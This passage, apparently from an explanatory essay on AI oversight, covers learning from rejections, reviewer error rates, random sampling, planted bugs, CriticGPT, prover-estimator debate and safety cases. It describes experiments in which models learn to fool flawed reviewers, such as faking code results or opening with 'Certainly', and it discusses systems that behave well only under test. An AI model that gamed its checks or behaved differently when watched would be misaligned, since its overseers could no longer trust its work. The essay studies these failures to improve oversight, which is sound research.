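Their own method also gives the model responses to move towards. The model writes 11 responses to each request, which no person approves, and training makes these more likely relative to the one a human rejected. This cut the harmfulness score to −4.27 and raised the share of comparisons won to 62%. Conventional training on all the human preferences, including approvals, achieved −3.16 and 40%.

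However, the model's own responses were good enough only with the help of instructions from the researchers, including moral ones, meant to make them less harmful and more varied. Without these instructions, harmfulness was 1.09 and the model won 22% of comparisons, little better than with penalties alone.

In another test, on a model called Phi-3-mini, Duan and colleagues added responses that GPT-4o had selected for quality. These endorsed examples made the model more helpful than rejections alone had, raising its helpfulness score from −2.16 to 0.78, but harmfulness hardly changed (from −15.13 to −15.35).

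### Why labelled falsehoods help a detector

Rejected examples have a different advantage when the task is to detect errors. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove that an algorithm can always learn to tell whether a language model hallucinates (produces false statements) if it sees both correct statements and false statements labelled as false. If it sees only correct statements, this is impossible in most cases.

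In their model, each possible world is a set of true statements. The detector is given a list of possible worlds but not told which one is real. It receives true statements from the real world one at a time, and can check whether the language model would produce any particular statement. After each true statement it receives, it guesses whether the language model hallucinates. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

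A case with whole numbers in place of statements shows why true examples aren't enough. Suppose the true set is either all positive whole numbers or only those from 1 up to some limit. The language model produces every positive whole number, so it hallucinates exactly when there is a limit.

1. The detector sees the number 1 over and over. The true set might contain only 1, so the detector must eventually answer "hallucinates".
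2. The number 2 then appears, followed by more repeats. The limit might be 2, so the detector must eventually answer "hallucinates" again.
3. The same thing happens with 3, 4 and every later number.
4. Every number has now appeared at some point, so the list fits a world with no limit. In that world the model never hallucinates, but the detector has wrongly said that it does infinitely many times.

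With labelled false examples, the detector can answer "doesn't hallucinate" until it receives a false statement that the language model would produce, and answer "hallucinates" from then on. If the limit is 5, the number 6 will eventually appear with the label "false", and the detector will find that the model produces it. The strategy ignores the correct statements and uses only the labelled falsehoods, as refutation uses counterexamples.

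Karbasi and colleagues make strong assumptions. Every statement is clearly true or false, the labels contain no mistakes, and every possible statement eventually appears with its label. There may be infinitely many possible worlds, but they must be countable, so that they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The model's outputs don't depend on a prompt, and computing time is unlimited. The theorem also guarantees success only "in the limit", so a user can never tell whether the detector has had enough examples for its "doesn't hallucinate" verdict to be reliable. Someone also has to recognise the false statements to label them, and the theorem doesn't make that any easier.

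### How much random error training tolerates

Real reviewers make mistakes in both directions. In ordinary training, a false acceptance rewards a bad output and a false rejection penalises a good one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a simplified model in which these errors are random. With A as the false acceptance rate and R as the false rejection rate, the outcome depends on

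J = 1 − A − R

If J is above zero, good outputs earn rewards more often than bad ones, and the trained model eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect reviewer, though the reviewer's errors slow it down. If J is below zero, the model gets steadily worse. This assumes that the model already produces good outputs sometimes, since training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

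In this theory, neither kind of error is worse than the other in the long run. A lenient reviewer who passes 60% of bad outputs and rejects 10% of good ones has the same J, 0.3, as a strict reviewer who passes 10% of bad outputs and rejects 60% of good ones. But according to Rad and colleagues' formula, the model improves about 1.6 times as fast with the strict reviewer when nearly all of its outputs are bad. The lenient reviewer has the same advantage when nearly all are good.

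Experiments differ on how much error is harmless. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs while randomly reversing some of the test results. When they reversed up to 20% of the results, performance stayed within one percentage point of what training with correct results achieved. At 30% it stayed within about two points, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

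Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that models learn less well from wholly incorrect answer keys than from correct ones, contradicting earlier research that had reported little difference. They checked a dataset behind the earlier claim and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, a model trained on the remaining wrong answers was 8–10% less accurate than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box.

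They found similar harm from ordinary human mistakes. They had to correct 372 of 600 examples sampled from a dataset used to train models to turn questions into database queries. Training on the uncorrected examples lowered accuracy by 5–12% across five models.

The two papers differ less at low error rates. With 10% of the answers wrong, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of only 1.5%. Much of the remaining disagreement may come from the kind of error. A wrong answer key gives the same wrong verdict every time, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, and usually reversed the results for a whole group of attempts at once. Each reversal trains the model in the wrong direction, but correct results outnumber reversals. With 20% of results reversed, the average push is still in the right direction and has 60% of its normal strength.

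Neither experiment can show whether false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. A wrong answer key causes both, because it rewards the wrong answer and penalises the right one. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two either.

### How training finds a reviewer's blind spots

A model can't learn to exploit a reviewer's random errors, because the same kind of output will pass on one occasion and fail on another, but it can learn to exploit errors that always occur in the same circumstances. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such systematic errors by training two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect automatic reviewer and gave it one deliberate flaw at a time.

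| Reviewer's flaw | What the models learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects right answers written in English | To answer in Chinese, or to add repeated words that fool the language detector | Delay, then recovery |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | To give approximate answers | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | To start with "Certainly" and then reason mostly correctly | Improvement stops early |
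| Accepts any answer containing "python" | To write something like computer code and make up its result | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

In these experiments, systematically rewarding bad outputs did much more lasting harm than penalising good ones. A model whose good answers of one kind are rejected learns to give good answers of another kind, so false rejections become rarer. But false acceptances become more common, because the model learns to produce more of the bad answers that the reviewer accepts. With the reviewer that accepted approximate answers, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, which left the model little to learn from.

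False rejections can do permanent harm if the model cannot avoid them. For example, the model learns nothing about a type of problem if a reviewer rejects every answer to it. Apart from such cases, the results support stricter checks in training than in deployed review, which is the balance OpenAI aims for with code.

A reviewer's average error rates before training poorly predict how training will turn out. The reviewer that rejected English answers began with a false rejection rate near 100%, yet the models recovered. Accuracy could collapse even when the initial false acceptance rate was very low. In another test, Egashira and colleagues changed a reviewer that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. This reviewer made fewer errors at the start, but training with it went worse, probably because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate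 or underestimate.

It matters more how often the model already does the thing that fools the reviewer, and whether that behavior occurs alongside good work. Starting a sound solution with "Certainly" is harmless, but code that contains an invented result replaces the solution. Blind spots are also more dangerous on hard problems, where correct answers are so rare that most accepted answers may be wrong even before training reinforces them.

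Something similar may happen with a less artificial reviewer. In one of Plesner and colleagues' experiments, a small language model predicted whether each program would pass its tests, and those predictions served as the reward. The rewards kept rising, but the programs' real performance peaked at 0.70 and then fell to 0.65. When the reward came from running the tests, performance peaked at 0.90. This was a single training run, and the researchers didn't establish what led the model to misjudge the programs. Human reviewers can be misled too. In 2024, researchers found that training language models on human approval raised the error rates of the people evaluating them.

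Training on rejections alone should weaken this pressure, because it doesn't reward the bad outputs that the reviewer misses, but it doesn't remove the pressure. In the four-answer example, suppose C is right and B is a wrong answer that the reviewer can't recognise. Rejecting A raises B from 30% to 43% and C only from 15% to 19%. Egashira and colleagues rewarded every output that passed, so their experiments don't show how much difference leaving out the rewards would make.

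Occasional access to a better reviewer can help. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect reviewer on one training step in ten, the models that had stopped improving early mostly recovered. With the flaw that made accuracy collapse, this only slowed the collapse, and they had to use the perfect reviewer on every second step to prevent it. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that fooled the flawed reviewer and combined it with correct answers.

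## How failed attempts at refutation can support an endorsement

Even if nobody can reliably endorse an AI system's work by reading it, someone can try hard to find a flaw and fail. The more likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one, the stronger the reason to rely on the work. If a reviewer skims a 300-page proof and notices no mistake, the proof is hardly more likely to be correct than before.

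Let D be the chance that a search reports a problem when the output is bad, and R the false rejection rate. Like any other pass, a clean search multiplies the odds that the output is good by

Likelihood ratio = (1 − R) / (1 − D)

Suppose 80% of outputs are good, so the odds that an output is good are 4 to 1. The table shows how a clean result from each of three searches would change those odds.

| Search | D | R | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the output is good after a clean search |
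|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 90% | 10% | 9 | 97% |
| Superficial | 20% | 10% | 1.1 | 82% |
| Random objections | 50% | 50% | 1 | 80% |

High-stakes uses need a far better search. To raise the chance that an output is good from 80% to 99.9%, the likelihood ratio has to be about 250. Even a search that never raised a false alarm would have to catch 99.6% of bad outputs.

AI reviewers have sometimes fallen far short of that. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 83 scientific papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had confirmed. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Even if o3 had never raised a false alarm, a clean result from it would have multiplied the odds that a paper was sound by only about 1.3. But only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a confirmed one. Newer models may do much better, but a user would have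 to measure that before relying on a clean result from them.

Searching again for flaws helps less than one might hope. In a single run, o3 found about 18% of the errors, and in four runs combined it found 38%. If the runs had been independent and all the errors equally hard to find, four runs would have found 56%. Likelihood ratios from separate searches can be multiplied only if the searches miss flaws independently, and reviewers often miss the same flaws.

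A machine-checked proof avoids the problem because it covers every case, but most work has no such proof. Without one, someone has to estimate D or find a way to raise it.

### Random checks

An organisation can estimate how often a system fails by checking a random sample of its work. If the system fails on a share f of its tasks, the chance of finding no failures in n random checks is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. With a failure rate of 1%, 300 checks would turn up no failures only about 5% of the time, so an organisation that finds none in 300 checks can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For large samples with no failures, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.

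| Clean random checks | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

At ten minutes each, three million checks would take one person about 250 years of full-time work.

The limit applies only to failures that the checker recognises. If the checker catches half of all failures, 300 clean checks put the failure rate below 2% instead of 1%. If the checker never recognises a certain kind of failure, the sample puts no limit on how common that kind is.

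The calculation also assumes that the sampled tasks are like the ones that matter. Suppose an AI agent handles a million tasks and would steal money on the 100 that give it access to a company's bank account. A random sample of 300 tasks has only a 3% chance of including one of them. The company could check all 100 if it knew which ones they were, but it may not.

Sampling fails more completely if the system can tell when someone is testing it. A system that behaves well in tests and badly in real use could pass three million tests without giving any evidence of how it behaves outside them. Secretly sampling its real work would avoid this problem, but the check may come too late to prevent harm.

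Sampling is therefore best suited to low-stakes settings, a term *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) takes from Christiano. In these settings, a few bad actions can't cause extreme harm by themselves, so average behaviour is what matters. In high-stakes settings, even one failure may be unacceptable.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

Planting known errors gives a direct estimate of D. Jan Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, recommended doing this in a randomised trial. Researchers take an AI system's answer to a real question and put a flaw into a copy of it. Each reviewer then sees the original or the flawed copy, chosen at random. The share of flawed copies that reviewers flag estimates D, and the share of originals they flag estimates R if the originals are good.

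Someone in Leike's audience objected that reviewers might notice signs of editing without noticing the flaw. An AI reviewer could be especially good at spotting these signs if the same model had introduced the flaws. Leike agreed that removing the signs could be difficult.

An organisation can compare what two reviewers find when they search the same work separately, without planting any flaws in it. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists.

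1. The first reviewer found 10 of the second reviewer's 15 flaws, or two-thirds.
2. If the first reviewer also found two-thirds of all the flaws, those 20 flaws imply a total of 30.
3. Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws.
4. That leaves about 5 that neither of them found.

The estimate assumes that the reviewers miss flaws independently and that all flaws are equally hard to find. If both reviewers mostly find the easy ones, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. There could be another 30 flaws that neither reviewer can recognise, and the lists would be the same. False alarms make the estimate too high because the two lists seldom share them. If 5 of the first reviewer's 20 flaws were not real, removing them would lower the estimate from 30 to about 23.

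Planted errors can mislead too, if they are easier to find than real ones. Mahmud compared the two kinds on 42 hardware designs. Each design had one version with a real bug written by an AI code generator and another with an artificial bug made by changing a single operator. The 12 reviewer models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that a changed operator stands out, while a real bug sits in code that the generator wrote to look right.

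The difference matters a lot for endorsements. The models rejected about 22% of the correct designs in either case, but a pass from these reviewers multiplies the odds that a design is correct by about 44 based on the artificial bugs and by about 14 based on the real ones.

Real bugs can also make a reviewer look too good, depending on how researchers collect them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used two sets of bugs in ChatGPT's code, one planted by people and one of natural bugs that people had already noticed. The planted bugs were harder for people to find, partly because the natural set could include only bugs that someone had already caught.

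### Confirming flaws that an AI system points out

An AI assistant might raise D by finding flaws that people would miss. Leike argued that people are bad at spotting subtle bugs in a large codebase, but can confirm one fairly easily if an assistant points to the line and gives an input that makes the code fail. Christiano made much the same argument about security holes.

People's ability to confirm flaws mainly reduces false alarms. It lets an assistant report anything slightly suspicious, because people will discard the false reports. But people can't confirm a flaw that the assistant never mentions, so D still depends on how well the assistant searches. Leike acknowledged that people and their assistant might not find every problem in a codebase.

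Leike hoped to repeat the process with increasingly hard tasks. People would train an assistant on tasks they can judge unaided, use it to judge harder tasks, and train a better assistant on those. He thought even one such step could make much AI-written alignment research safe to use, because people could confirm any flaw that mattered once somebody pointed it out. But it is hard to know whether a particular piece of research falls within that step or beyond it.

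In the earlier essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike defends the more general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Some of his evidence comes from the NeurIPS conference, where writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. He notes that two committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject papers, and on 94% of decisions about which papers deserved special attention. But given how few papers the committees in the 2021 experiment accepted or singled out, chance alone would have produced about 65% and 94% agreement.

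Leike also cautions in the essay that work designed to fool a reviewer may be much harder to judge than ordinary work. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would probably overlook it. A commenter discussing *A minimal viable product for alignment* raised the related problem that selecting research that looks good to reviewers also selects research that fools them.

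OpenAI tested assisted criticism first on summaries and then on code. It reports that in the first experiment, people found 27% of the flaws planted in misleading summaries when working alone and 45% when they could read a model's criticisms. If there were no false alarms, a search that found no flaws would be about 1.8 times as likely for a sound summary as for a flawed one with the model's help, up from about 1.4 times without it.

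The second experiment was much larger and used CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise ChatGPT's answers. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then ranked several criticisms of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write the kind they ranked highly. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer.

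CriticGPT also invented many more problems than people did. Criticisms with more comments were more likely to include both the real bug and a false or trivial one. The researchers could adjust this balance by favouring longer or shorter criticisms, but they didn't know which would be best for training.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete criticisms than contractors working alone, and reported fewer invented problems than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted comments but less often added new ones. This fits Leike's argument, since the people mostly confirmed or rejected what the model had found. But OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that invented problems sometimes led contractors to make mistakes.

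CriticGPT was also useful for rechecking old endorsements. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without seeing any criticism, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had picked out, and it doesn't measure how many bad answers CriticGPT failed to flag.

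The code in these tests was short, and a comment could point to the location of each planted bug. A problem caused by how several files work together might be much harder to find or explain.

### Rewarding an opponent for finding the flaw

Debate rewards an AI system for defeating another system's argument, which gives it a reason to search hard for flaws. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a code review. One system writes a change, and its opponent claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function to defend it, and the opponent objects to one library call in the trace. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. A person can then settle the debate by checking the version number, without understanding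 the rest of the code.

When a skilled opponent can't win, that is evidence for the change. Experiments give this some support. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, adding a critic lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the false rejection rate about the same. The judges had therefore become better at telling good answers from bad ones, rather than just stricter.

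The other two pairings showed no benefit. Their critics were no better than their judges at recognising wrong answers, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement, so most of the benefit came from a single independent criticism.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment in which debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. But judges who are still wrong more than 40% of the time can't support a confident endorsement.

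### Flaws that neither side can find

A debate can end without anyone exposing a flaw even though both sides know there is one. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people about physics questions in which the dishonest side could often build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

One example is a very large number that is known not to be prime, but whose factors nobody can find. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, and supports this by picking a value X and arguing that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range, almost every piece that the judge examines will be correct.

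An honest argument can look the same to the judge as one with a hidden mistake. In both cases, one debater says there is probably a mistake somewhere, the other says there probably isn't, and every step the judge checks is fine. The failure to find a mistake means little because the opponent couldn't have found one even if it existed.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw in it if it were wrong, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Suppose a judge checks 20 random steps of a 1,000-step argument and finds no flaw. If one bad step is enough to ruin the argument, the judge had only a 2% chance of finding it, so the clean check multiplies the odds that the argument is right by only 1.02. If it takes at least 100 bad steps, the chance of finding one was about 88%,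 and the clean check multiplies the odds by about 8.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, defends a claim, and the other, the estimator, judges how likely the parts of that claim are to be true.

1. The prover splits the claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each one is true.
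3. The prover picks one and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until a person can judge what is left.

The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Suppose the prover has made ten claims, and both systems know that one is false but not which one. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't reliably tell which of these estimates are too high or too low, so it earns almost no points. An honest prover that knows all ten claims are true can say 90% is too low and be right every time.

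The method works only for arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable, meaning that small errors about the parts can't overturn the conclusion. If a conclusion depends on all ten claims being true, a dishonest estimator can say that exactly one is false without saying which. The estimator is then wrong by only 10 percentage points about each claim but completely wrong about the conclusion. The honest prover earns little for pointing out such small errors.

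A conclusion that rests on a majority of the evidence can be much more stable than one that a single error would overturn. If 66 of 99 studies support a drug, 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. If only 50 support it, one wrong study would be enough, just as one wrong step is enough to break a long proof in which every step is essential.

The prover also has to know whether the smaller claims it makes are true. The prover and the estimator need similar knowledge and computing power, because a much stronger prover may be able to hide things from the estimator. If only stability is missing, a dishonest prover still can't expect to gain, so the method remains safe on average, but it will reject some correct arguments. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by how an earlier version defined stability.

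In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes admired the technical work but doubted that it settles the original problem, which Barnes described as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A method that rejects any argument that might be obfuscated protects against bad conclusions, but it also rejects honest arguments that look similar. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they have not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments.

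A newer version of debate lets researchers calculate D. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), the opponent can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the opponent picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure.

Suppose a debater lists two-thirds of the published papers as supporting a conclusion, but fewer than half actually do. At least a quarter of the papers on the list must then be wrongly included, so checking one at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie. If ten randomly chosen papers all turned out to support the conclusion, the odds that the conclusion is right would be multiplied by at least 18, assuming the judge makes no mistakes.

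The chance of catching a lie in one debate shrinks when the debate has more levels. If each paper's correctness depends on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, the chance is at least 1 in 64. About 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching the lie, which is far less work than judging all 970,000 claims at the lowest level. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats people's judgements only as answers to individual questions. Their guarantee holds for each question, not just on average like the 2025 guarantee.

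It is less clear whether systems will learn to debate honestly in practice. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models with prover-estimator debate on reading comprehension questions. The provers often broke claims into largely unrelated parts, and the estimators' probabilities showed no steady improvement. Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which favour honesty in theory don't necessarily produce it in practice, but they don't consider this a refutation of the theory. They say that small models and shallow debates probably contributed to the failure, though model size doesn't fully explain it. They didn't test whether the method prevents obfuscated arguments, because the models hadn't learned the basic task.

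### Safety cases

A developer who wants to release an AI system needs to combine such evidence into an argument about the system as a whole. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. The burden of proof is on the developer, so a reviewer's failure to find fault in the argument doesn't show that the system is safe. Leike's essay also places the burden of proof on the developer for each new system.

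Planted errors can show how good the reviewers are, random checks can put an upper limit on the rate of ordinary failures, and debate can expose bad reasoning. But someone has to endorse the assumptions that connect these results to real use. The summary of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists several. Even with a solution to obfuscated arguments, the sketch relies on good human input, a guarantee that training explores enough of what the system could do, and training that continues while people use the system. Its claim of success covers only low-stakes settings.

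It is hard to establish that human input is good by looking for failures, because debate judges may share a bias. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving acknowledged that a systematic bias could make the whole method unsafe. AI-written safety research is a worrying case because people like to be optimistic that a new safety method will work. A debater could win by appealing to that optimism, and the judges wouldn't count the result as an error.

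Brown-Cohen and Irving show that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable, but they ask whether a human judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent. For example, ten studies that all use the same faulty dataset may look like ten separate reasons to believe a conclusion.

Developers also have to make a positive judgement about the setting in which a system is used. Calling a use low-stakes means claiming that no small number of bad actions could cause extreme harm, and months without an accident can't prove that. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises AI safety cases for concentrating on justifying a system after it is built. In established safety engineering, a safety case helps people find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, starting with its design. People still have to decide which harms to consider and how much remaining risk to accept.
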